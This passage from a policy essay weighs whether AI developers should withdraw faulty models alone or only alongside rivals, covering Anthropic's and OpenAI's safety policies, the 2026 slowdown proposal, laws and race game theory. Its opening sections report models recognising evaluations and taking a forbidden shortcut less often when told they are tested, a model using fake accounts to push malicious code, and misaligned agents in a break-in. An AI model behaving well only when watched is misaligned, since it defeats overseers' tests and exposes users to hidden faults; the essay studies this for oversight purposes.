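| Catches 30% of faults | 140 | 720 | 16% | 57% |

With the weaker test, a developer that drops every flagged model does only a little better than one that doesn't test at all. The last column also matters for willingness to drop models, because when more than half of the flagged models are sound, a manager who wants to keep a profitable one can correctly point out that the alarm is probably false. A second test would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but they may well not be, since a model that recognises one test may also recognise the other.

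Recent models often suspect that they are in a test. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

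A model can consider this possibility and still behave as it would have otherwise, so the 96% can't be used directly in the calculation. Anthropic's own audit looked for cases where the suspicion affected the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored high on this measure, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse.

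The small experiment by peralice offers an estimate for one tempting task. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task measured behaviour. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which fell from 57% to 53%. The drop for Fable 5.2 would be a proportionally bigger loss of sensitivity than the drop from 70% to 30% in the example, though peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether its successors behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the tests.

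Supporters of the commercial argument can point out that a model that behaves well only in tests will misbehave at work, where customers may catch it. If customers noticed half of the 140 faulty models that passed the weaker test, and developers withdrew them, the faulty share would fall from 16% to about 9%, nearly as low as with the better test. If customers noticed only one in ten, the share would be about 15%. Customers would also find these faults only after the models had gone on sale, when withdrawal costs more.

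## The view that restraint works only if rivals or governments share it

A developer may know that its model is dangerous and still doubt that withdrawing it would help anyone. If rivals keep selling equally dangerous models, the world is hardly safer, and the company that held back has less money and less influence over what happens next. People who reason this way favour conditional restraint, in which a developer holds back if its rivals do the same or if a government requires it of all of them. They think unilateral restraint, holding back whatever rivals do, sacrifices a lot and achieves little.

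How much of the danger continues elsewhere depends on what the danger is. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one willing model, so withdrawing one achieves little while an equally capable one stays on sale. But a model that might cause a disaster through its own misbehaviour is a separate source of risk. Suppose that two companies each use a model with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is

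1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8%

and it falls to 5% if either company retires its model. The benefit is smaller if both models would fail in the same circumstances, or if customers who move to the remaining model make it more dangerous by relying on it more.

The argument also holds only if rivals' models misbehave about as badly. If a company retires a deceitful model and its customers move to an honest one, the danger does not continue elsewhere. Conditional restraint makes most sense when the whole field shares a fault, or when the worry is how fast everyone is building more capable systems, which is mostly what concerns the best-known advocates of this view.

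### Anthropic's 2023 promise and what replaced it

The idea has most clearly affected Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic matched sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, to what its models could do. It promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay new ones, whenever it could build them faster than it could put the right safeguards in place. The company called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies.

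Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. It retained that commitment when it revised the policy in October 2024, although a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. On 24 February 2026 it rewrote the whole document. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious list of what the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says of the industry list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, compares the new version with the original commitment to pause.

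Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which nobody can get a good result by acting alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

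In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) also describes what it learned from the old one. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and governments had in any case turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards planned for later models might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from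 national security agencies.

These difficulties are real, but they don't by themselves justify dropping the promise to pause. A company that can't build a safeguard can still pause without anyone's help. Being unable to build one is a reason to give up the promise only if pausing would do little good, which depends on what rivals would do. Uncertain test results could equally be a reason for caution, and Anthropic reports that it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure.

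Anthropic's own history offers some support for acting alone. It put its first stricter set of safeguards into effect in May 2025, mainly to stop models helping with chemical and biological weapons, and found the burden reasonable. It also reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its 2023 announcement. But neither fact shows what would have happened if restraint had required a larger sacrifice, since publishing a policy is a much smaller sacrifice for a rival than holding back its best model.

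### When Anthropic would still delay a model

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Its appendix on competitors describes three situations, two of which would oblige the company to delay. Those two apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research rather than by behavior such as lying to customers. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

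The appendix first covers the case in which Anthropic is in the lead, meaning that it has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. In that case, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival can end it by catching up, even if the model is no safer.

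Another clause applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a convincing case that catastrophic risk is contained. A single careless competitor at the frontier therefore makes the clause inapplicable. When it does apply, Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' overall level of protection and to delay until it has done so.

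The remaining clause, headed "General upleveling", covers individual safeguards. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for about the same effort or less, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. The company doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime.

No clause commits Anthropic to a delay in the situation that Carlsmith and *AI 2027* describe, in which rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless. The omission is deliberate, because Anthropic thinks holding back alone would do the least good there. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A company that can't observe its competitors' internal work may struggle to establish either that it has a clear lead or that everyone else is safe.

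Anthropic can still choose to delay. In April 2026 it added that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, which its policy page describes as a clarification of what was already true. In the appendix, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that the three clauses don't cover. For a misbehaving model, this freedom matters more than the formal promises. Anthropic's company plan for AI systems that might sabotage important work is to report on their capabilities, their tendencies and its monitoring. The industry list calls for a strong argument that the systems won't sabotage such work, which may include evidence that they don't tend to deceive or manipulate users. Anthropic expects to meet that standard too, but won't guarantee it.

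Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who appoint some of the directors. If they rely heavily on the argument that the company's models add little to the danger from other developers' models, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must also explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it did to warn the public. These rules make that argument harder to use privately than any other, which is a sensible check because the argument is tempting. But the board can change the policy after consulting the trust, without needing its approval.

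### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI had allowed for the same reasoning ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower its safeguards in a risk area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

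The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but a less careful rival can still influence its standard. Suppose, on an invented scale, that OpenAI requires protection of 80 and a rival releases a comparable system with protection of 20. If OpenAI judged that the overall risk would barely increase, it could drop to 30 and still be more protective than the rival. If four other companies each made the same judgement in turn, the total increase in risk might be large even though each step looked small.

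OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's change in that OpenAI keeps its safeguards until a rival has acted, whereas Anthropic has withdrawn the general promise in advance. Both companies were thinking mainly about severe harm. OpenAI's clause concerns dangerous capability, where the marginal argument is strongest because a criminal can use the rival's system instead. The clause does not permit OpenAI to keep selling a deceitful model just because another company sells one, though an executive could apply the same reasoning informally without any outsider seeing it.

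### The proposal to pace the frontier

Anthropic returned to the problem in September 2026, this time asking everyone to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that a more capable group that was no better behaved might be able to take over the entire internet within 6–12 months.

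The plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its own employees. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, their governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators this access whatever its rivals did. Amodei thought some agreements between companies would face legal difficulties without government support, presumably because competition law may prohibit rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

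*Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google supported a coordinated slowdown, and that more than 1,000 AI researchers had recently signed a statement in favour of one. The executives' support is good evidence that they feel pressure from one another. It is weaker evidence that they would accept any particular limit, because supporting a slowdown that needs everyone's agreement commits them to nothing until everyone agrees.

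President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters that "negative forces" were predicting things that wouldn't happen, and that "whoever wins AI wins". The objection depends on the assumption that China would keep going and use an American slowdown to catch up. Chinese state media called the proposal an American strategy of containment, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Beijing had some grounds for suspicion, because the essay also proposed that Washington keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

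The companies were waiting for the government, and the government would not act because of China, so conditional restraint had now failed to start at both levels. Still, the positions were not completely fixed. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the stance of China's leader, Xi Jinping. By November, Amodei was praising the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

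On 29 September, six AI companies also signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. The accord may make the companies' safety practices more alike, but it falls far short of an agreement to pause together. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

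Critics objected instead that a slowdown would suit the companies already in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race could make AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asked why the industry should police itself at all. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that Trump's allies also dismissed the executives' fears as exaggerated or self-serving. These critics could cite Amodei's own essay, which promises more time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

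Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on what it limits. Under a cap on capability, a company six months behind can catch up in six months. If every company must instead halve its rate of improvement, the order stays the same and the follower takes longer to reach the leader's present position. Expensive audits could also shut out small firms, although Anthropic's policy recommends sparing them unnecessary burdens. If the people proposing a rule stand to gain from it, that is a reason to let someone else write it, as Karpf suggests, but it doesn't show that the rule would be bad.

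Anthropic took some steps alone two months later. On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes this as a delay to the model's training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes it as a delay to the model's release and a limit on employees' use. Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60–90 days before any developer could use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version by itself. The difference between the two waiting periods is a rough measure of how far Anthropic's restraint depends on others.

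The delay was also a small test of what restraint costs. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, although investors who believed the company was giving up its lead should have sold. One morning's share price is poor evidence, however, because investors may have been relieved about something else or expected rivals to slow down too. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also made one promise that doesn't depend on rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

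### Reasons to hold back alone

In December 2022, Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* questioned whether AI development is a race. It argued that the payoffs determine whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma, as people often assume they do. In that dilemma, each developer does better by rushing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither rushed. But if a reckless system would probably destroy its builder along with everyone else, reaching it first has little value, and a company may do better to hold back even while its rival rushes.

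A numerical example shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose a company values coming first at 100 and a catastrophe at 0, and each company that rushes adds an independent 20% chance of catastrophe. Its rival is already rushing. If the company holds back, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80%, but it will certainly come second. If it rushes too, that chance falls to 64%, but if catastrophe is avoided, the company has an even chance of coming first.

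| Value of coming second | Expected value of rushing | Expected value of holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.64 × 70 = 45 | 0.8 × 40 = 32 | Rush |
| 70 | 0.64 × 85 = 54 | 0.8 × 70 = 56 | Hold back |

The choice between rushing and holding back changes when coming second is worth about 67. An executive will rush if they think losing to a rival would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, but not if they find losing tolerable. Executives can also persuade themselves that their own model is the safe one, and that holding back would let someone worse shape the future. Anthropic's reasoning is partly like this. When both companies would agree to hold back is a further question for game theory, but Grace argues that nobody should take the answer for granted.

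Grace also argues that people have slowed or avoided plenty of technologies with economic value, such as human cloning and, in many countries, nuclear power. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because in most of those cases governments or professional bodies restrained everyone at once, and no company was earning billions of dollars a month from human cloning.

The claim that a company loses influence by falling behind is also open to doubt. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic sets an example and market pressure brings others along. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and reports that those companies soon become more interested. But Amodei concedes in a footnote to the November essay that this still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026)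 responds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it has less reason to build the most powerful models first, which encourages its competitors to race. Mowshowitz also considers the standard Anthropic sets far too low.

Another difficulty is that a promise to hold back if others do is useful only if the others believe it. Anthropic's rewrite showed that the company could abandon its best-known promise before keeping it required much sacrifice. Amodei says that the company has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz answers that it sometimes, but not always, makes sacrifices to do the right thing. A competitor deciding whether to slow down would have to guess whether Anthropic would do so this time.

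The rewrite also drew a public protest. On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the abandoned commitment to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic announced its delay 12 days after the statement. Amodei called the delay proactive and said that no safety incident had prompted it, but public criticism may well have contributed to the decision. Although the company had dropped its promise to pause, it was still willing to do so, at least for six weeks.

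### What law adds

A law can meet the main objection to acting alone because it also binds rivals. The European Union has the strongest such powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But its authority over sales covers only the European market, so a developer that withdrew a model there could still sell it elsewhere and use it internally.

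American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will also require frameworks from January 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster says is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, with audits starting in 2028.

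Disclosure can make a misbehaving model more embarrassing to keep, but the developer still decides whether to retire it. Disclosure may also encourage companies to make only easy promises, because California can penalise a company for breaking its own published framework. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework and describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary.

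The fines differ enormously. New York can impose up to $1 million for a first violation. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, and at that rate a company takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. A European fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue. (The real figure would probably be lower for a fast-growing company, because the Commission would use the previous year's turnover.)

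The earlier decision rule shows what such fines might change. The table applies it again to the developer that kept a faulty model rather than lose $2 billion in profit and $3 billion in business to rivals. In the first case, the developer is certain to pay a fine if it keeps the model. In the second, there is no fine, but a rule takes equally faulty rival models off the market.

| Situation | Cost of keeping ($ billion) | Cost of withdrawing ($ billion) | Choice |
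|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 2.5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Keep |
| Fine of $1 million | 2.501 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Keep |
| Fine of $1.5 billion | 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Keep |
| Rivals must withdraw the same kind of model | 2.5 | 2 + 0 = 2 | Withdraw |

Even the European fine doesn't change this developer's decision, although it would if rivals stood to take less than $2 billion. A developer that expected to escape the fine half the time would count it at half its size. A rule that binds everyone does change the decision, because customers have no better alternative. That is the best argument for shared restraint, but it applies only if the rivals' models have the same fault. If they don't, customers will leave for better models, and there is no reason for the law to prevent that.

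Amodei wants federal law to go further. Johnson reports two options: limiting the computing power companies may spend on AI research, or blocking new models until matching safeguards exist. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for developing safeguards, and suggests that a federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted. The essay also argues that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the regulations. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that liability alone could be enough. If a company can't pay for the damage it might cause, the threat of a lawsuit doesn't make it take the full damage into account.

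Any shared rule also needs someone to check that companies follow it. Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture as embedded evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, although it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, under which it can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. METR now works inside both companies, so it could in principle tell whether each is keeping to a common standard. Anthropic says it will often lack this information about its competitors. But neither company has given its evaluators the power to stop a release, and confidentiality may prevent METR from telling one company what it learned at the other.

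## What game theory and race experiments say about holding back alone

Whether a company gains or loses by holding back alone depends on how its rivals respond. Economists and AI researchers study such situations with games, simplified mathematical models in which each player's result depends on everyone's choices. They usually look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, so companies might keep racing even though they all want to slow down.

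### Cutting safety to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

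A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", measures how much teams dislike a rival's win. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader would like to be completely safe, but the follower could then overtake it by taking fewer precautions. To beat a leader with safety s, the follower must go just below s − D. It would then win the race and succeed with a probability of about s − D, so overtaking is worth about s − D to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The follower therefore stays back if

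s − D ≤ (1 − e) × s

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader picks the highest safety level that meets this condition, so s equals D/e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The follower then gets 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader raised its safety to 0.8, the follower could win with safety just under 0.5 and get more than the 0.32 it would get by staying back. So the leader stays at 0.5, and the chance of a disaster is 50%. If the leader could be completely safe without being overtaken, both teams' expected values would double, from 0.5 to 1 for the leader and from 0.2 to 0.4 for the follower.

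By the same formulas, if the leader takes full precautions anyway, the follower wins with safety just under 0.7, and the chance of a disaster falls from 50% to about 30%. Holding back alone makes the world safer in this game because the follower no longer has to cut its precautions so far to win. But it also lowers the leader's expected value from 0.5 to 0.28.

A lead of 0.6, or enmity of 0.3, would be enough for complete safety. When the teams are exactly level, the winner takes no precautions.

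### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 0.6 and the teams' abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
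| 5 | 67% | 75% | 72% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than cutting corners. If abilities range from 0 to 5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.4% to 2.4%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

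In this game, the race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. That is a reason for outside evaluators to be cautious about publishing which company is ahead. It doesn't show that companies should hide whether they are holding back, because the teams in the game choose their safety level only once and can't respond when a rival slows down.

More recent work also finds that extra competitors add risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. The firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and each puts a larger share into speed when more firms are in the race. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative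 expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

The critical number also determines whether giving each firm more resources is dangerous. If there are fewer firms than this, they use some of the extra resources for safety and the risk of catastrophe falls, but if there are more, the risk rises. A cap on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with very few companies.

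### When two companies can pace each other

Real companies can slow down, watch what a rival does, and speed up again, rather than choosing their safety level once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analysed a game of this kind in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* in September, shortly after Amodei proposed pacing the frontier. They asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe speed without a government forcing them.

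At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is its total past progress, measured in years of work at full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g, slower than racing. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face a yearly risk λ of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk can grow with the distance above the threshold, but the arithmetic is simplest when it is constant.

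A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises, and shrink at a lower rate β as its rival's does. When the two advance together at full speed, each firm's profits therefore grow at α − β. The firms discount future profits at a rate r. If they start level with each other and with the safety threshold, they can both pace, which means advancing exactly as fast as safety, or they can both race. The value to each firm, in multiples of its current annual profit, is

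pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

With a discount rate of 0.15, net profit growth of 0.1 and a safety speed of 0.5, pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10. Racing is worth 12.5 if the annual risk is 3%, 10 if it is 5%, and 6.7 if it is 10%. Both firms would therefore prefer pacing together to racing together if the annual risk is above 5%.

That comparison doesn't determine what the firms will do, because neither controls the other. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs. Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria. If g is 0.5, α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the cutoffs are 5% and 15%.

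| Annual risk above the threshold | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Only racing |
| 5% | 10 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff matches the joint comparison. A firm that starts level and races gets at least the racing value whatever its rival does, so it won't accept pacing when pacing is worth less.

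The upper cutoff is higher because a firm loses more profit growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. When both firms pace, each gives up some growth from its own progress but loses less to its rival's. In the example, each loses 5 percentage points of profit growth a year. A leader that paces while its rival keeps racing loses the full 15 points, because the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. If the annual risk is 10%, avoiding it is worth 5 points of growth but not 15, so each firm will match the other, whether it paces or races. A firm that is level with its rival has even less reason to slow down alone, since the rival would cross the threshold anyway and expose both of them to the same risk.

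Conditional restraint therefore has a clear advantage between the cutoffs. The firms can sustain it if each paces as long as the other does and threatens to race permanently if the other stops. Faster safety progress and greater patience each make pacing easier to sustain.

Even when pacing is an equilibrium, the firms may not pace from every starting point. Suppose they are level with each other but already above the threshold, and the annual risk is 10%. They can pause until safety catches up, but the risk continues while they wait. With the numbers above, a joint pause is worth more than racing only if safety will catch up within about 3.2 years; otherwise, the firms keep racing.

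Hidden capabilities make cooperation harder still. In a variant of the game, a firm's new capability stays invisible to its rival until a fixed time has passed and the firm deploys it. During that time, the firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival can't quickly undo, so it gains more by cheating when the delay is longer. The firms in the example can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about 5.8 years if the annual risk is 10%, but only about a year if it is 6%. A delay of a few months would matter only when pacing was barely better than racing.

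That result may be too optimistic, because the variant assumes that an undeployed model brings neither profit nor risk, while internal use can bring both immediately. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking companies' internal progress, if they can report it without breaching confidentiality.

### How a rival responds when one company stops

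In an earlier game, one firm stopping is enough to make its rival stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at full speed until they choose to stop for good. The danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends when both have stopped, and they keep the profits from what they have built.

Suppose one firm stops and the other sees it immediately. The remaining firm alone now causes any further risk, and it stops too once that risk outweighs the extra profit from further progress. The first firm can foresee this, so it has no reason to fear that its rival will race on past that point. In every equilibrium, both firms stop by then.

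Competing firms may stop at the same level of technology as a monopolist would. This happens if a year of progress raises a firm's profits by the same percentage however advanced its rival is. But if that gain is 30% a year, both the competing firms and the monopolist stop only when the annual risk of disaster reaches 30%, because they consider only their own profits.

The argument depends on firms noticing quickly when a rival stops. If they notice much too late, racing forever can become an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. Each firm would also like to stop second, so that it can check that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is reckless and will never stop. When trust is low, sensible firms race until disaster. When trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race to the end, and better monitoring can make things worse by encouraging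 each firm to wait for proof. Two sensible firms become very unlikely to race forever only when trust is high.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that one firm's restraint can spread. If a company commits to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. But competitors must believe the commitment, which is a problem for a company like Anthropic that has already withdrawn a promise to pause.

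Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic, concluding that the size of a catastrophe makes no difference to whether companies race. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a company's rival is certain to deploy a dangerous system that has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe costing everyone C. If the company deploys too, the chance of catastrophe stays at 20%, and the company has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100. If it waits, it has no chance of the prize.

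deploy: 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × C = 40 − 0.2C

wait: 0 − 0.2C

Deploying is better by 40 however large C is. With C at 1,000, the company expects to lose 160 by deploying and 200 by waiting, so it deploys. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region" and shows that this region grows as the cost of catastrophe rises. Smaller disasters that serve as warnings don't help, because the winner still takes nearly everything.

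Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that one company's restraint leaves the danger unchanged. Suppose instead that each system adds an independent 20% chance of catastrophe. If both companies deploy, the total chance is 36%.

deploy: 0.64 × 50 − 0.36 × C = 32 − 0.36C

wait: 0 − 0.2C

Now the company waits if C is more than 200. If C is 1,000, it expects to lose 328 by deploying and 200 by waiting. This version is closer to the case of a model with faults of its own, while Tan's is closer to that of a fault rivals share or misuse by criminals. The assumption that the runner-up gets nothing is also extreme for companies that sell to overlapping groups of customers, although it may suit a race between countries for military superiority. Tan proposes making developers liable for a large enough share of the damage, which would raise the cost of deploying, and sharing the winner's profits,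 which would reduce the loss from coming second.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models countries that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the countries think losing control would be bad enough, each one pauses out of self-interest. If they think it somewhat less bad, they may need to trust each other to pause together. If they fear it less than coming second, they race. When one country is clearly ahead, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A leading company can therefore be willing to hold back and still have reason to worry that doing so will encourage its rivals.

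Stafford and Trager (2022) describe one possible answer, a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

### People in a simulated race

These results assume that players calculate carefully, which people often don't. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Players choose between safe and unsafe development in a game adapted from *To regulate or not* (Han and other colleagues, 2019).

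Of 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Each person played a company racing against one other, and in every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step. Unsafe moved them by 1.5 steps and also earned more points right away, 2 or 2.4 a round depending on the opponent's choice, compared with 0.6 or 1 for Safe. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round.

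Choosing Unsafe also raised the risk that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. One who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. The loser kept their earlier points. If both players always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 61 points when the maximum risk was 10%, 27 when it was 60% and 7 when it was 90%. If both always chose Safe, each could expect 59.

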